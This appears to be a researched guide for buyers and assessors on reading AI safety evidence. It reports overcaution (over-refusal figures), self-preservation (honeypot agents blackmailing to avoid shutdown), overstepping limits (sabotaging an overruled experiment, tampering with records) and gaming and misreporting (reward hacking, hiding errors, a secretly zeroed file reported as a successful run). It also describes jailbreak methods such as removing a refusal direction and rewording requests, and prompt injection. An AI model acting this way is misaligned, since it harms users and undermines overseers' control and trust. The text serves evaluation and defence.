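Researchers can also study how much of a model is involved in refusing. If only a few parts are, someone who can edit the model may be able to disable its refusals.

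*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews several findings of this kind. One study traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Another attributed more than 90 per cent of the effect to about 5 per cent of neurons, and a third bypassed refusals by changing a single neuron.

Refusal may also depend on a single pattern of activity. To find it, researchers subtract a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding the pattern makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Xie and colleagues removed it from a Llama-3 model with ordinary refusal training, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.2 to 83.5 per cent. They then trained the model to refuse even while they randomly removed the pattern, which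 brought the rate down to 0.2 per cent. Attacks like this require access to a model's internals, so they matter mostly for models that anyone can download.

The training method affects where in a model's network the refusal signal is strongest. Nguyen and colleagues compared imitation of written refusals, imitation with added reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and a preference method called ORPO. In Llama and Qwen models, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers under plain imitation and ORPO, but built up gradually through the network when the training included reasoning. They wanted refusal to be spread over many components, with no loss of general ability and behaviour that small edits could correct, but no method achieved all three.

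### Refusals that depend on alarming words

A buyer who uses a model through a website cannot edit its neurons or write the start of its answers, so a more practical worry is that its refusals may depend on the vocabulary of harmful requests. Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested this in *Intent Laundering* by removing alarming language from well-known safety tests while keeping the purpose of each request.

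Golchin and Wetter began by examining the tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, was full of blunt wording that a real criminal would probably avoid. More than 45 per cent of its requests were also nearly identical to another in the set. They removed the near-duplicates, which left 207. This repetition makes a perfect score weaker evidence of a low failure rate. By the rule of three, no harmful answers in 520 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 0.6 per cent, but 207 trials support a limit of only about 1.4 per cent.

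OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then rewrote each request in neutral language, sometimes with a different setting. Ten models answered both versions. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, and a reworded request counted as a success only if the answer was unsafe and practically useful for the original purpose. The table shows results for four of the models on AdvBench.

| Model | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, neutral wording |
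|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% |
| Average of all ten | 3.9% | 87.5% |

On two other test sets, the averages rose from 10.6 to 79.1 per cent and from 3.5 to 88.1 per cent. When the researchers reworded the failed requests up to four more times, every model's rate reached at least 90 per cent.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words drive most refusals. The drop is large and consistent enough that wording must matter a great deal, but the experiment can't show exactly how much, because it changed the setting of some requests as well as their vocabulary. Neutral requests also contain less evidence of bad intent, and a careful human expert might answer some of them too. The same model wrote the requests and judged the answers. The researchers also ran several of the tested models with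 little or no reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped those models work out what a request was for. The rates apply to deliberately disguised requests, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a refusal rate from a public test. GPT-4o refused or safely handled every original AdvBench request, so its score could not show how it would respond to the reworded ones.

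### Wrongly refused harmless requests

A model that reacts to vocabulary will also over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests, like a pharmacist's question about which dose of a drug would be fatal. Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the commonly used XSTest.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models in different ways, then measured both kinds of error. They took the harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of requests whose purpose is disguised.

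| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused | Gemma: harmful answers | Gemma: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitation | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Imitation made Llama refuse ten times as many harmless requests but reduced its rate of harmful answers to disguised harmful requests by less than eight percentage points. Someone who tested this model with a few frightening-sounding questions would find it extremely cautious, yet it still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the disguised requests. Gemma did much better with reasoning, which cut harmful answers by about 20 points with almost no over-refusal. The comparison between methods is imperfect, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used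 a different training set.

Developers can also trade one error for the other by changing a single setting. When Xie and colleagues varied how often they removed the refusal pattern during training, over-refusal in Llama-3 rose from 20.0 per cent with no removal to 49.5 per cent with constant removal. They chose a middle value, which gave 28.5 per cent. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own, since a model that declined everything would score 100 per cent. Such a model would also be unlikely to cause a scandal over dangerous text, so over-refusal can help a developer avoid scandal while making the product worse.

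### Safety beyond the refusal mechanism

These findings do not prove that a model's safety is only a surface layer. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, accept that some refusal behaviour is modular, meaning that researchers can alter it separately from the rest of the model. But they point out that finding a localised refusal mechanism does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter". A model might also act safely without refusing, by being honest, asking about a user's purpose or giving safe advice. The findings also come from particular models and may not carry over to others.

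Some evidence points to deeper recognition of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reported that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. The signal was strongest when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So a model can contain information about harm that its visible answers do not reflect, and a developer could use that information to stop an answer partway.

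Developers can also start safety training earlier. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added the label "safe" or "unsafe" at regular intervals to the text on which a small model first learned language. The model learned to label its own output as it wrote and to stop when the label was "unsafe". After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with more than 75 per cent for a conventionally trained model. The low rate depended on the provider adding some safety examples to the fine-tuning data and controlling how the model ran. Without those protections, the rate rose to 79.5 per cent.

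Filters outside the model can prevent harm even if its own refusals are shallow, because a filter that checks the complete answer doesn't depend on how the answer began. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of disguised requests get a harmful answer from the model and that the filter misses 5 per cent of harmful answers. If the misses are unrelated to the wording of the request, 1 per cent of the requests succeed. If the rewording that gets a harmful answer from the model usually gets that answer past the filter too, close to 20 per cent could succeed. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend combining several defences and testing them against attacks that adapt to them. A buyer should also check that the filter covers its own way of using the model, since a filter on the public chatbot may be missing from the version that businesses use.

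### What to ask the developer for

The most informative figure is the difference between refusal rates for direct requests and for reworded requests with the same purpose. The smaller the difference, the more likely it is that the model responds to what people want rather than how they ask. The developer should test with rewordings that were not used in training.

The assessor should also ask for refusal rates in every language the model's users speak. Translating an English test is not enough, because Ulurmak and Kurban cite research in which safety results depended on the country as well as the language. A request that sounds harmless in one country may refer to something dangerous in another.

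Refusal rates late in a conversation matter because a user can split a harmful request across many messages that each look innocent. The developer should state how many messages each test allowed and whether every test began with a fresh conversation. Agents need separate tests because a model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when working as an agent.

The developer should also report how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests. This rate and the other figures must come from the same version of the model, with the same instructions, settings and filters. Otherwise, the developer could quote the refusal rate of a strict version and the helpfulness of a lenient one. The assessor also needs to know who or what judged the answers, and how many attempts each request got.

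A buyer can run a small version of this test. A hospital could have its pharmacists write 100 harmful requests in ordinary professional language and 100 legitimate ones that sound alarming. If the model gave no harmful answers, its failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three. But if it answered 40 of the harmful requests, the hospital would have found a problem within a day or two that it could not have detected from a year without scandal.

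## Checking whether a fix works outside the cases it was trained on

A fix can leave the cause of a failure in place. For example, some models have refused a request but complied when someone reworded it. The same problem affects image software, hiring tools and agents.

### The gorilla label in Google Photos

In 2015, shortly after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

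Journalists later checked how the app had changed. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), they searched 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked these words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported a smaller test, with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans, so it returned fewer kinds of primate than it had five years earlier. Google said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

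These tests showed that Google had blocked the labels, but they could not show whether the classifier, the part of the software that decides what a picture shows, still confused Black people with apes. With the labels blocked, users don't see these errors, however often the classifier makes them.

Other evidence about the cause is mixed. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people, and the company says it has since diversified its images. But according to another person who worked there, Google's Nest security camera later mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed this before release. The camera's errors show that blocking a word in one product doesn't prevent similar errors in another, though they don't show that the Photos classifier was still faulty, since the camera was a different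 product.

Google may have good reason to keep the block even if its classifier is now excellent. Photos had 500 million users when WIRED tested it. If each of them had 100 photos of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce about 50 offensive labels, and one could be enough for a scandal. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label for a similar reason. The block is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier is bad. With the label blocked, though, years without another gorilla scandal are no evidence that the classifier works well.

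### How training can reward hiding a fault

Google's staff decided to block the label. Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because people who rate a model's work can reward only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences mathematically for RLHF.

In their model, J is the average true value of what an AI does, and J_obs is the average value raters give it based on what they can observe. Training on the ratings pushes J_obs up. Doing better work raises both, but an AI can also raise J_obs alone by making bad work look better.

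One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time whatever the agent does. A working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −4 because the user can repair it, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user finds out much later.

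When the log contains no message, the rater has to guess why. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −10, and an 80 per cent chance that it skipped the step, worth 0. The rater then values an empty log at −2.

| | Agent shows errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value when the installation works | 10 | 10 |
| True value when it fails | −4 | −10 |
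| Value to the rater when it fails | −4 | −2 |
| Average true value (J) | 3 | 0 |
| Average value to the rater (J_obs) | 3 | 4 |

Showing errors is better for the user, but hiding them gets better ratings, so training favours hiding them. To get equally good ratings, an honest agent would have to raise its success rate from 50 to about 57 per cent. If that is harder than hiding errors, training will probably produce an agent that hides them.

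Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An AI shows it if raters overestimate its work more than they would for some reference behaviour, and its J_obs is also higher. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which an AI gets raters to underestimate it less but does less valuable work, for instance by filling the log with detail nobody wants. They proved that if the top-rated behaviour is not among the truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not get the top rating, the top-rated behaviour must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

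The result holds even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. It describes where training leads with unlimited ratings, and a real model may never try hiding its errors. In the example, showing errors gets better ratings than hiding them once the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 40 per cent. When Lang and colleagues simulated their version of this task, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

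Inspection can also remove the incentive. If the rater examines the actual computer in a quarter of the cases with an empty log, the average value of an empty log falls from −2 to −4, and the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. An assessor should ask what the raters could see when they judged the fix. If they saw only the agent's final message, the ratings may have risen only because the messages improved.

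### Prejudice that feedback training did not reach

Raters, like users, can also miss a fault that is visible only across many answers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports such a fault in models that had learned to avoid open racism.

The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked what the speaker was like. One version of the test paired each of 2,019 tweets with a translation that had the same meaning, so only the dialect differed. The prompts never mentioned race. For each text, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

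To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. People had rated how favourable each adjective was, from −2 to 2. The table shows the average rating of the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or their dialect.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
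| When given African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more favourable, but the covert ones changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. The two models may have differed in more than human feedback, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. But testing GPT-3.5 only with direct questions about African Americans would have suggested that OpenAI had solved the problem, even though the covert stereotypes remained.

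The covert prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of the standard dialect. When the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of speakers of the standard dialect. Courts don't decide cases this way, but an employer might well use a model to screen applicants' writing.

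Hofmann and colleagues blame gaps in the training data. Developers knew about open racism and trained against it, but the common feedback datasets had no examples that taught models to treat the two dialects equally.

These models were from 2023 and earlier, but later work suggests the problem has lasted. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten downloadable models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than the American standard when the speaker was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. The experiment measured the models' word probabilities, not actual housing decisions. An AI model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers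 checked them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as politeness and laziness. Dialect bias was considerably larger when a model saw the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet together than when it rated each alone, although this did not hold consistently for every version of Meta's LLaMA. The researchers then trained models to give the African American English version the score the standard version had received. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it compared the two versions.

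An employer who uses a model to rank applicants needs test results from side-by-side comparisons. A developer could honestly report less dialect bias based on ratings made one at a time, but the employer's shortlist might still be nearly as unfair as before.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas models in the 2024 experiments had been more favourable when asked openly about race. This is possibly because the earlier prompts named a group of people and the later ones named a way of speaking, which developers may have paid less attention to. If so, even when race was mentioned openly, the models' good behaviour depended on how it was mentioned.

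### Reward hacking and behaviour that depends on the setting

For agents, the most important gap is between what a model says in conversation and what it does when it has tools. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might make its program exit with a success signal before the tests run.

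In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack on coding tasks could make a model misbehave far outside coding. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team told a model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked, and tested it in unrelated situations. The model that had learned to hack also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious people.

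MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training on ordinary chat requests. It behaved well in chat-like tests but stayed misaligned in agent tasks, so a buyer who spent an afternoon chatting with it would probably have approved it.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from reward hacking, using more varied situations in safety training, and, most surprisingly, inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to hack, and that has to be fixed separately. But the bad behaviour does not spread, perhaps because the model no longer learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

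Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated parts of the experiment with open models and public tools to find out whether the result depended on Anthropic's own models and methods. Their models usually learned to hack, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses on three of the tests for four training runs in which models learned the hacks from documents.

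| Model and run | Direct questions about alignment | Chance to disrupt a monitor | Chance to frame a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

These results support the idea that misalignment depends on the setting. Olmo 7B gave misaligned answers to about one direct question in 18, but in one run it framed its colleague about two times in three. Repeating the training with a different random start lowered the framing rate by 26 percentage points, so developers can't assume that the same training will produce the same behavior.

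The results give weaker support to the claim that reward hacking caused the misalignment. Training on the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before they had hacked anything. Olmo 7B also became somewhat more misaligned in a comparison run where the hacks didn't work. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack from the documents.

Another experiment in 2026 produced reward hacking with almost no wider misalignment. The researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the hacks on their own. Both models cheated often, including on some new kinds of task, but they scored close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' misalignment tests. Telling a model during training that hacking was terrible, which might have taught it to see itself as bad, made no difference. The models may have learned a collection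 of tricks rather than a general disposition. Another possible explanation is that the invented documents in the other experiments had linked hacking with malice.

Reward hacking can therefore lead to much broader misbehaviour, but often it doesn't, and nobody can yet predict from the training alone which will happen. An assessor who learns that a model cheats at coding can't tell from that, or from the model's polite answers, whether it would frame a colleague.

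### Training on examples and training on reasons

Anthropic found the same gap between chat and agent work in models it had released. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for agents.

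The failures appeared in honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In the best-known one, an AI agent reads a fictional company's e-mails and learns that an employee who is having an affair is about to shut the agent down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. Other honeypots gave models the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

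Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of situations similar to the honeypots, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. They then had the model produce responses that also explained its ethical reasons, and training on these worked much better.

Their most efficient training data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule for a good cause, and the model gave careful advice. The model had no tools and was not under threat itself.

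| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models did equally well on the honeypots but differed in a broader automated audit, which tested for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on situations like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues therefore call direct training on the test risky, since it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Here a developer observed the suppression explanation in its own models.

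This problem also affected commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and had a blackmail rate near zero, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero without that training. A buyer who compared these scores would have seen no meaningful difference between the two models, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the honeypot training.

Explaining reasons was not enough on its own either. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Two datasets could both be described as "ethical advice with reasons" and have very different effects, so a developer's description of its training can't replace test results.

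Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were useless for the exercises. The benefits of the methods were cumulative.

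In a smaller experiment that tested for research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar name made the model fall back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. This was one older model in one test, but many companies give their assistants a name of their own, and a hospital that renames its assistant should run its safety tests under the new name.

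All of this evidence comes from the company that made the models. The company does not fully understand why the methods work, and it tested them mostly on its small and medium-sized models. The central comparison is still unusually informative, because the researchers trained the same model in different ways and measured the results both on cases similar to the training data and on cases very different from it.

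### Other failures after the blackmail fix

Anthropic applied the new methods to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for failures other than blackmail in those models and in other companies' models. They used an AI auditor to run simulated workplaces, and they read the transcripts themselves.

In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, but its manager has overruled it and the experiment is about to start. In this role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted this only when the manager asked directly whether anything had changed. The model interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Claude models also interfered without permission, in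 up to 13 of 20 runs, but they always told the team.

Another simulation put an agent on the laptop of a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide it from investors. The agent could see the payment and a lawyer's instruction to wait for approval. In 13 of 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed company records in a way that could conceal evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 went too far in the opposite direction by warning the investors from the founder's laptop. In another set of cases, models coached people to disclose confidential information.

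In the most carefully controlled experiment, an AI judge read a transcript in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such behaviour out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that "compliant" transcripts would be used this way instead, it was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors.

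A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the errors. Adding an option to decline also helped, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7 per cent of the time under the original definition. Developers use AI judges to grade tests and search logs, so these errors matter to anyone who relies on a developer's safety figures.

The table compares four Claude models on the three kinds of failure.

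| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records | Mislabelled refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82.2% |

A model's result in one column would not have predicted its results in the others. Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with the founder's records, but it interfered with the experiment more than half the time and mislabelled most refusals. Opus 4.7 was the least likely to interfere with the experiment but the most likely to mislabel refusals.

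These failures don't show that the blackmail fix was superficial. Blackmail and mislabelling are very different acts, and the judges' written reasoning often appealed to ethics. Training a model to act on ethical reasons might make it more willing to overrule people when it thinks they are wrong, although the experiments did not test this. However, the interference and mislabelling show that a model can behave well when its own survival is at stake and still disobey over a moral disagreement.

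The percentages need the same caution as those from other provoked tests. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would make models fail, often adjusting them to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they had not found that model's weak point. The samples were also small, so a model that never failed in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of about 14 per cent.

### Asking what the fix was trained on

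When a developer says it has fixed a failure, the assessor should first ask what the developer changed. If it added a block, as Google did, the assessor has learned nothing about the underlying system and should look for the same fault where the block does not apply. If it trained the model, the assessor needs to know whether the training examples resembled the test the developer is now quoting, because a good score on that test is much weaker evidence if they did.

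The assessor can then test the model in situations that the training did not cover, starting with those it will face in deployment. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to rank patients' messages by urgency, and the developer says it has removed dialect bias by training the model to rate one item at a time. The hospital could add pairs of messages to the queue that describe the same symptoms in different dialects, and see which the agent ranks higher. It should do this with the agent's real tools, instructions and name. If the developer also trained on rankings, the hospital could test something else, such as whether the agent replies with equal care to both dialects.

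It also helps to run the new test on the version from before the fix, because otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the new version's failure rate is an improvement. Suppose the old version failed 20 per cent of the time on both the developer's test and the hospital's, and the new version fails 1 per cent of the time on the developer's. If the new version still fails 18 per cent of the time on the hospital's test, the fix removed 95 per cent of the failures in the cases it was made for but only 10 per cent in the cases the hospital cares about. If it fails 4 per cent of the time on the hospital's test, most of the improvement carried over.

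## Reading red-team results

A hospital can run a few tests of its own, but for most risks it has to rely on the developer's. Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a safety report published with a new model. Red teaming often takes up much of the card. If a developer writes that specialists attacked the model for weeks and found nothing serious, the hospital needs to know what they were looking for and how good they were at finding it.

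### How an exercise runs

Someone first has to choose which harms to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends Microsoft's approach, which starts from the damage a product could do where people will use it and works back to how that might happen. A developer that starts from recent headlines instead will mostly test for slurs and crude jokes. The same model needs much more careful testing for summarising patient records than for writing fiction.

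Fear of bad publicity affects spending on red teaming. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society based on 26 interviews and three public exercises, found that developers invest in red teaming before release partly because they don't want people to find faults in the first week. Faults found that quickly are mostly ones that a single screenshot can show.

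The developer then recruits attackers, who may be its own staff, outside specialists, paid crowdworkers, members of the public or other AI models. With medical AI, the main worry is wrong advice, which only medical experts can reliably spot, whereas almost anyone can recognise an insult. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a customer who pays for medical AI is unlikely to use it to produce swear words.

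Testers also need enough time and access. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release, which leaves time for harder problems. But testers who have only a chat window can't find out what the model would do with access to a hospital's e-mail and files.

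Attackers look for whatever counts as a success. If any offensive reply counts, the quickest way to score is to collect a lot of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* has a narrower target. It offers vetted specialists a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of harmful requests. The technique must obtain answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The narrower target keeps attackers focused on serious harm, but a reader would also want to know about partial successes, since four answers out of five might also be dangerous.

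At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and product teams develop the fixes. Findings can get lost between the two groups. Outside testers told Singh and colleagues that developers rarely explained what they had changed. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led a developer to withhold a model. One of those models was Bing Chat, which produced the Sydney scandal. A developer in a hurry may block the embarrassing examples and release the model anyway. Developers are more likely to deal with serious failures if they decide in advance which findings would delay the release, and then have testers attack the repaired model in new ways.

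Finally, the developer decides what to publish. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, although one developer released all 38,961 attacks. OpenAI's biology programme covers every finding with a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable when a finding could help someone make a weapon. But trivial failures are the safest to publish, so the published results can make an exercise's findings look less serious than they were.

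Confidentiality can also limit what the developer learns. Some contractors avoided raising a safety issue with the company that hired them so they would stay free to write about it later. A developer can keep the attacks secret and still publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and how severe the failures were.

### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what developers should report afterwards.

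They also surveyed 104 research papers. Sixty-nine dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. Research therefore leaned towards the kinds of output that had caused scandals, though the disputed category also included requests for bomb-making instructions.

Their review covers early practice and relies on what companies chose to disclose, so developers may have done better work in private. Later critics found similar gaps. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field still focuses narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. *Red teaming LLMs as socio-technical practice*, a study of red teamers, found that their idea of risk tended to leave out the context, the type of interaction and the particular user.

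These omissions matter most for harms that nobody intends. Microsoft's team tries to cover such harms by playing both attackers and ordinary users, such as people who have lost a loved one or are thinking about harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it. An exercise made up of attacks alone would miss these cases.

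### What an exercise can prove

When testers make a model fail, they prove that the failure exists and learn how much effort it took to find, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. They can repeat a request to see how often it gets a harmful answer, as Microsoft's team did when it sent an image generator each of its prompts 50 times to test for gender bias. But they need production traffic to learn how often real users ask for anything similar.

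Testers also cannot show that no failures remain. One practitioner compared red teaming to a Covid antigen test, in which a positive result is probably right but a negative one proves little. The same person told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe." In this view, proof has to come from separate measurements afterwards.

Suppose a system card reports 500 hours of attacks on a model's biology safeguards without a success. If successes come at random at a constant rate, the rule of three implies that attackers like these would need at least about 167 hours on average to succeed. But if real specialists work 20 times as fast, the result shows only that they would need at least about eight hours on average, or one working day.

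The total number of hours also doesn't show how long each person had. If an attack takes at least four hours to develop, 500 people with one hour each won't find it, while ten people with 50 hours each might find it several times.

Attackers vary greatly in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day public contest with 217 active players. About 98 per cent completed the first task, but only about 34 per cent solved the last. If a developer had hired three of these players at random, there would have been a 29 per cent chance that none of them had solved the last task.

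The developer can show how strong its attackers are by having them attack an older model with known weaknesses under the same conditions. If they break the old model in an hour but can't break the new one in 500 hours, the new safeguards are probably much better. If they can't break the old one either, their failure against the new one is very weak evidence that it is safe.

Old attacks are a weak test too. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) rebuilt well-known attacks from earlier papers and tried them on newer models, with no success in 40 attempts. The true success rate could still be about 7 per cent, and an attacker who adapted to the new models might do better. The paper also found that the high success rates in published work came mostly from older models or from the weakest model tested, so red-team results can also make current models look less safe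 than they are.

### Large public competitions

Public competitions attract far more attackers than a developer could hire. The two largest sets of results here concern AI agents.

| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, results published 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% | 22 |
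| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, results published 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first competition. The second tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model was vulnerable. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest.

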